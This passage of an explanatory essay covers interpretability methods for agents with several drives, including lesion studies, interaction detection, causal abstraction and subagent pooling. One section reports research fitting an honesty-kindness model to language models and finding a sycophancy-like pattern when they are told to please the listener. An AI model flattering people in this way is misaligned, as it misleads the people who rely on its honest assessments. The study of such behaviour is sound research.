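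That chain is easy to follow only after much simplification. The replacement model has 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues pruned each prompt's map of influences, or *attribution graph*, by removing features and connections that contributed little, and then grouped the remaining features by hand. Even in this example, the model used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the chain, so a single fact involved more than one mechanism.

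"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (March 2025) reports that its attribution graphs gave worthwhile insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The researchers based this figure on their own judgement and describe it as hard to quantify precisely. They also say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the share of the model's behaviour that they could fully explain must be far smaller than a quarter.

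### Understandable parts and the whole

Understanding a large agent's parts and how they connect doesn't guarantee understanding the agent, so explaining it one part at a time, perhaps with a separate researcher for each small circuit, may not work. For example, an engineer can know how a transistor switches a current, how to build a processor from transistors and how to train a neural network on that processor, and still not know how the trained network does what it does.

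Understanding the parts can still be useful despite this argument, and transistors are also the best example of how. A few transistors make a NAND gate, whose output is off only when both inputs are on. Once we know this rule, we can ignore the voltages. Gates combine into circuits that add binary digits, and those circuits combine into a unit that adds whole numbers. At each level we need to know only what the parts below do, so we never have to think about thousands of transistors at once. Engineers manage large factories and software projects in much the same way.

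Engineers design systems so that the parts affect one another in limited, predictable ways. Training doesn't normally reward a network for being easy to divide up, and drives that share neurons or rescale one another can make a neat division misleading. Even an engineered system can surprise people who have a good general understanding of it. Dividing a trained network among thousands of researchers would leave the hardest part, working out how the pieces affect one another, until the end.

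Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what researchers can learn from a system's parts and wiring when they set aside the designer's account of its levels. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor that Atari's game console used in nearly identical form. They knew all the connections between its 3,510 transistors and could record the voltage on every wire. The "behaviours" they studied were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

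They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some of those 385 stopped only a single game, which could be mistaken for evidence that the processor had a transistor dedicated to *Donkey Kong*.

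Jonas and Kording found transistors in a microprocessor whose removal stopped only one of three games. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Presumably only one game failed because it relied on the operation in a way the others did not. Knowing which game stopped doesn't reveal what the transistor does, and Jonas and Kording thought the pattern was unlikely to extend to other games. A researcher who labels a neuron after the one test that fails when it is removed could similarly mistake what the neuron does.

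Some of the transistors that seemed to do nothing may have had substitutes. Finding out would require removing transistors in combination, and the processor has 6,158,295 pairs to test in each game.

Other methods had similar problems. An analysis of the wiring grouped the transistors into several "types", although the processor has only one physical type. Some of the groups matched real differences in use, such as storing a value from one moment to the next. But these results didn't explain how the processor reads an instruction, carries it out and stores the result, which is what an engineering student would learn.

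Jonas and Kording suggested that researchers might have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated one mathematical operation throughout the test instead of running a game, which uses too many functions at once. Researchers studying an agent with several drives therefore have reason to begin with situations that engage only one drive, as long as they then test the drives together.

### If only a few interactions matter

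All of this would take much less work if most of the possible interactions were close to zero. Two studies provide some evidence that they are. Goals and harms were largely additive in Jaipersaud and Creager's study, and the gates that contributed most to the output in Chen and colleagues' circuits were additive.

*SPEX* (2025) introduced a method that takes advantage of such cases. It masks different parts of a prompt, records how a language model's output changes and looks for a small set of interactions that accounts for the changes. Earlier methods for measuring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. A set of 1,000 inputs contains 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, so the method can't test each one separately.

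On large inputs from three datasets of long texts, SPEX reproduced the model's outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that gave each part of the input a separate effect. In one dataset, where answers must combine information from several passages, the interactions SPEX found also matched links that people had marked. These results support the idea that a fairly small number of interactions between parts of a prompt can explain much of a model's output, though internal mechanisms might combine differently.

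Whether interactions are few also depends on how we write them down. SPEX uses a *Fourier transform*. For this purpose, we can code each part as +1 when present and −1 when absent, and write the behaviour as a weighted sum of products of these codes. The earlier interaction formula uses 1 and 0 instead. For an agent with ten switches, the two methods can give very different numbers of non-zero terms:

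| Behaviour | Interaction formula | Fourier transform |
|---|---|---|
| Speed equals the number of switches on | 10 | 11 |
| Acts only if all ten are on | 1 | 1,024 |
| Acts if an odd number are on | 1,023 | 2 |

The additive agent is simple under either formula. The other two look simple under one and very complex under the other. A claim that an agent has few interactions is therefore incomplete without the counting method, just as a claim that two drives interact is incomplete without a scale.

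SPEX also requires tens of thousands of runs of the model, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. Butler (2025) observed in *ProxySPEX* that interactions in language models are often hierarchical. If three inputs interact, for instance, some of the pairs among them usually do too. ProxySPEX exploits this by fitting an ensemble of decision trees to the model's outputs on masked prompts and extracting the important interactions from the trees. The features it selects influence the output over 20 per cent more than those selected by methods that ignore interactions.

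This shortcut can fail when there is no hierarchy. Fitting procedures usually build a decision tree by adding one useful question at a time. In the agent that acts when an odd number of switches are on, no switch is useful by itself, because turning it on doesn't change how often the agent acts, averaged over the settings of the others. The procedure would have no good first question to add and could easily miss the rule.

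Random masking can also miss behaviours that depend on rare combinations. If a behaviour requires 20 parts of a prompt and each part survives masking half of the time, all 20 will be present in only about one run in a million. The behaviour would probably never appear in tens of thousands of runs. Removing one part at a time from the original prompt would reveal such an AND gate immediately, so researchers who suspect one should include runs that remove very little.

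Butler also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in a model answering questions, and found interactions both within and between layers. Accounting for these interactions allowed more heads to be removed than methods that score each head separately would allow. So even when the important interactions are few enough to find, ignoring them can lead researchers to remove the wrong parts.

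## Describing many mechanisms as one agent

A description of a whole agent can leave out details of its parts that make little difference to what it has to predict. In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave one condition under which this works. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts form groups, with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups.

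His example was a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, but the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. Take two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. This matrix gives invented rates at which one cubicle warms another, in degrees per hour for each degree of difference between them:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
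| A1 | – | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 0.40 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.40 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | – |

If all four cubicles start at different temperatures, they change like this:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| After 5 hours | 23.0 | 22.8 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| After 100 hours | 18.1 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

In the first few hours, we can work out how the temperatures in room A even out while almost ignoring room B. Over several days the rooms affect each other, but only through their averages. If A1 and A2 had started at 30 and 18, their average would still have been 24, and room B would have followed the same course. Simon pointed out that one thermometer per room is enough after the first few hours.

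An agent's drives might form groups. If the mechanisms for finding food interact strongly with one another but only weakly with those for avoiding danger, we could explain a single meal without the danger mechanisms. To explain a whole day, we might need only one number for the danger mechanisms, such as the overall level of threat.

Simon used a safe to show how much easier a problem becomes when its parts can be solved separately. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a blind search would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500.

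Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but common in nature. He noted an exception in economies, where consumption has strong links to most industries. A set of neurons that every drive uses would be a similar exception. Gates cause another problem. Simon's result is about systems like the building, where each influence is proportional to a difference, but a gate lets a weak signal from one group switch another group on or off when that group is near its threshold.

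### Matching interventions

A simpler description is likely to exist when a system is nearly decomposable, but we also need a way to check a particular description. In *causal abstraction*, a simple causal model counts as an account of a network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this to a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that the network first calculates P = X + Y and then adds Z. To test it, researchers could run the network on 2 + 3 + 4 and replace the activations that supposedly hold P with their values from 5 + 1 + 8. P should change from 5 to 6, so the network should answer 6 + 4 = 10. Other hypotheses predict other answers:

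| What the replaced activations hold | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| X | 12 |
| X + Y | 10 |
| Y + Z | 11 |
| X + Y + Z | 14 |

This is activation patching with an exact prediction for each patch. Pîslar and colleagues measure how faithful an explanation is by its *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patches for which the network's answer matches the prediction.

A value such as P may be spread over many neurons, so the researchers used a method that adjusts a set of directions in the residual stream until patching along them gives the predicted answer as often as possible. Because the hypothesis guides this search, a good match is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the directions without using the hypothesis.

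Matching results also don't necessarily show where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. A stricter version, *constructive* causal abstraction, gives each variable in the simple model a separate block of the network's variables. For an agent with hunger and fear, researchers could then replace one drive's block without changing the other's.

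### Different models for different inputs

In the adding network, X, Y and Z were separate up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the total remained. No single account fitted the layers in between well. X + Y matched better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so Z isn't available when it processes Y.

Only the hypothesis that some activations hold X + Y + Z was perfectly accurate at every layer. But it is trivial, because it means only that something in the network carries whatever determines the answer. A more specific hypothesis that is right for 70 per cent of patches could be mostly correct or thoroughly misleading.

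Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined several simple models and used each one only for the inputs it fitted. For each model, they looked for the largest group of inputs within which patches gave the answers it predicted often enough. They kept the model with the largest group, removed those inputs and repeated the search on the rest. They assigned any remaining inputs to the trivial model. In the combined model, the input determines which calculation is active.

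This procedure makes explicit the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs that have a non-trivial explanation. The researchers also trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (true and not false)". When they required perfect accuracy, each simple model covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75 and 88 per cent. When they accepted 80 per cent accuracy, every model, alone or combined, covered all the inputs.

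Part of the gain comes from the procedure itself, which starts with the model that covers the most inputs and then adds others, so the combination can't do worse than its best member. The procedure also scores patches only between inputs in the same group, so it doesn't measure what happens when the inputs come from different groups. It assigns inputs to groups based on the patching results, so it lists which inputs belong to each group but doesn't give a rule for membership. Predicting how the network will handle a new input would require finding what the inputs in each group have in common.

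### Mappings that fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raised a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the mapping between the network and the simple model can be. They proved that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm.

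The adding network shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose every sum leaves different activations in some layer. A flexible enough mapping could identify the original sum from those activations and look up X + Y in a table. After a patch, it could translate the new value back into whatever activations make the later layers give the predicted answer. The patch would succeed even if the network had never calculated X + Y, because the mapping would supply that value itself.

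Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, on the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. With flexible mappings, they reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that couldn't do the task.

One response is to allow only linear mappings, which match variables to directions in the activations. Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to these mappings. The restriction also has some empirical support. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. But researchers have mostly searched with linear methods, which would tend to miss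 non-linear representations.

Some researchers restrict the mapping further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for example, uses linear mappings that cannot amplify the activations. One reason for tighter limits is that even linear mappings can join causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable researchers are looking for, as *Parasite Features* (2026) reports. In one case, a subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But the most restricted mappings, which only rotate the activations, failed to find meaningful variables in harder tasks.

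As a control, researchers could apply the same kind of mapping to a trained network and an untrained copy, and credit the explanation only for how much better it matches the trained one. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that the simpler the mapping an explanation needs, the more of the calculation the network is probably doing itself.

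### Pooling subagents

Another approach is to treat each drive as a small agent and work out when several of them make up a larger one. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent each subagent as a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. They interpret these probabilities as both preferences and predictions, so a subagent's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to it.

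*Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities:

P(o) = Σ βᵢ·Pᵢ(o),

where Pᵢ(o) is the probability that subagent i gives to outcome o, and the weights βᵢ add up to 1. This is equivalent to picking one subagent at random and letting it decide. *Logarithmic pooling* averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead:

log P(o) = Σ βᵢ·log Pᵢ(o) − constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Drives whose effects add in logits, as goals and harms largely did in Jaipersaud and Creager's study, combine in this second way.

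Suppose an animal can rest, eat or drink. The probabilities below follow a construction by Lee and colleagues, with the two subagents labelled as hunger and thirst and given equal weights:

| | Rest | Eat | Drink | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.333 |
| Thirst alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.333 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.051 | 0.051 | −0.561 |
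| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.204 |

The last column gives expected scores. For a subagent alone, this is its average score if outcomes follow its own probabilities. For each pool, it is the average score if outcomes follow the pooled probabilities, which is the same for both subagents. *Unanimous benefit* means that no subagent's expected score is lower in the pool than alone, and the strict version requires every subagent's score to be higher. The logarithmic pool meets the strict version here, while the linear pool lowers both subagents' expected scores.

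Lee and colleagues proved that linear pooling can't benefit any subagent without making another worse off. Averaging different sets of probabilities spreads probability more widely across the outcomes, which lowers the scores on average. With logarithmic pooling, all subagents can strictly benefit at once when there are at least three outcomes, but for some groups no choice of weights achieves this. A group can also benefit as a whole while one of its subagents loses.

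With only two outcomes, two subagents with different probabilities can't both gain from logarithmic pooling. For example, if one gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9, pooling them with equal weights gives 0.79. The first subagent's expected score rises by 0.08 and the second's falls by 0.25. If the subagents favour opposite outcomes, both expected scores fall.

This impossibility depends on the weights adding up to 1, which makes the pool an average. If the two subagents added their log-odds instead, the probability would be 0.93, and both scores would rise. A network's components can add their outputs without this limit on the weights. Whether a set of components achieves unanimous benefit therefore depends partly on how researchers scale the probabilities they assign to each component.

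"Benefit" also has an odd meaning in this theory. Hunger benefits in the table because the animal rests more and eats less. Its expected score would be even higher (−0.106) if the animal always rested. This happens because the theory treats the most likely outcome as the most preferred one, which poorly describes a drive that makes an animal eat only occasionally but keeps it alive.

Any set of non-zero probabilities can be split into any number of different subagents. With two subagents, we can choose almost any probabilities for the first, then calculate the probabilities for the second that give the original set when the two are pooled. Finding a split that reproduces an agent's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the agent contains those subagents.

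Lee and colleagues also apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to have a good trait can make it easier to draw out the opposite one. They prove that if the model's overall probabilities must stay close to their original values, strengthening a benevolent subagent requires strengthening an opposed one or weakening similar ones. This is close to saying that a change must be offset to keep the total nearly the same, and it doesn't show that trained models contain opposed personas.

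The researchers call their results primarily theoretical and don't claim to have identified subagents in any particular model. Anyone testing the theory on a real network would first have to find components whose contributions to the logits match the proposed subagents. They could then ablate one component and check whether the output becomes the pool of the remaining subagents.

### A model of polite speech

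*Cognitive models*, which psychologists use to explain people's choices, also describe several drives with a few numbers. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues fitted a model of how people balance honesty and kindness to real language models. In each test, someone has made something, such as a cake, and asks what another person thought of it. The prompt gives the other person's true opinion, from one to five stars, and the language model chooses among eight replies: four descriptive words and their negations.

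The cognitive model gives each reply a probability proportional to

exp[α·(ω₁·information + ω₂·kindness + ω₃·impression)].

Information measures how well a listener could infer the true rating from the reply. Kindness is the rating the listener would infer, assuming higher ratings are more pleasing. Impression measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. A separate number, φ, describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The ω values weight the three drives, and α determines how consistently the speaker picks the best reply. The drives add inside the exponential, so they combine as in a logarithmic pool.

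People trying to be both honest and kind often say that a one-star cake was "not amazing". This compromise action spares the baker's feelings and still gives some information.

Murthy and colleagues fitted the model to systems that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in early 2025. When the systems had no instructions about goals, allowing a small amount of written reasoning raised φ by 0.23, meaning that they projected more concern for information. Allowing more reasoning had about the same effect. Instructions to be informative raised φ, and instructions to make the listener feel good lowered it sharply. People's φ varied much less, from 0.49 when they tried to be informative to 0.37 when they tried to be kind.

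The researchers predicted that sycophancy would appear as a low φ, a high weight on impression, and low weights on information and kindness. They found this pattern in systems they had told to make someone feel good. But impression and kindness both favour pleasant replies when φ is low, so telling them apart depends on finer differences between choices. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that a model this complex can be hard to estimate reliably. They suggest testing systems deliberately trained to be sycophantic.

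They also followed eight training runs that combined two open models with two sets of feedback data and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the method. The feedback data shifted the weights but didn't make the two models alike.

How good this explanation is depends on which of the three tests we apply. A person can easily follow it, since it consists of three weights, a balance and a measure of consistency. It also predicts choices on withheld data from the same kind of test, with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameter values. But random values are easy to beat. A simpler model without the impression term would be a better comparison, because it would show whether that drive improves the predictions.

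Predictions for ordinary conversation are much less certain. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that such models have mostly explained choices among a few fixed phrases. Murthy and colleagues ran into technical problems when extending their model to replies that a language model writes in its own words.

We can't predict from the fit what would happen if someone changed the network's internal parts, because nothing in the equation corresponds to a neuron or a direction. Someone choosing a system to give tactful feedback may not need to know. But a developer who wants to remove flattery without making the system blunt needs to know whether separate parts of the network carry the weights for kindness and information.

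Causal abstraction could supply the missing test. Researchers could treat the equation's three terms as variables and use a restricted mapping to look for each one in the network. They could then replace the kindness values for one reply with those from another prompt and check whether the choice changes as the equation predicts. If it did, and the same search failed on an untrained network, the cognitive model would describe both the mechanism and the behaviour.

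### Competing objectives

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* that the greatest challenge may be understanding how several competing objectives work together to produce an agent's behaviour. He argues that finding the agent's separate modules may be easier.

Zador's argument rests on the history of computer vision. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual system that respond to edges and others that combine information over a larger area. Computer scientists then built separate programs to detect edges, infer shape from shading and estimate motion, intending to join them into a complete system. For decades these systems failed when the lighting changed or something partly hid an object. Zador thinks neuroscientists could make the same mistake if they map the circuits for fighting and mating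 and assume they understand how an animal acts.

The comparison is reasonable, but it rests on one historical case. Vision programs may have failed because their individual parts were poor, and better ways of joining them might not have helped. Some of Zador's remarks about what AI agents cannot do are out of date, but this doesn't refute him, because training can produce a working agent without anyone learning how its objectives combine. He makes a similar point about vision, where it is still debatable how much the successful AI systems have taught us.

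We can use Simon's matrix to judge when Zador is likely to be right. If the links between drives are weak, we can study each drive separately and then add a few numbers for how they affect one another. If the links are as strong as those inside each drive, the drives aren't really separate modules, and most of the explanation has to cover how they interact. Researchers could estimate the strength of the links in a particular agent by changing one drive and measuring how much the effects of the others change. They would have to repeat the measurement over minutes and over days, because links that hardly matter during one meal can determine where the animal is by the end of the week.
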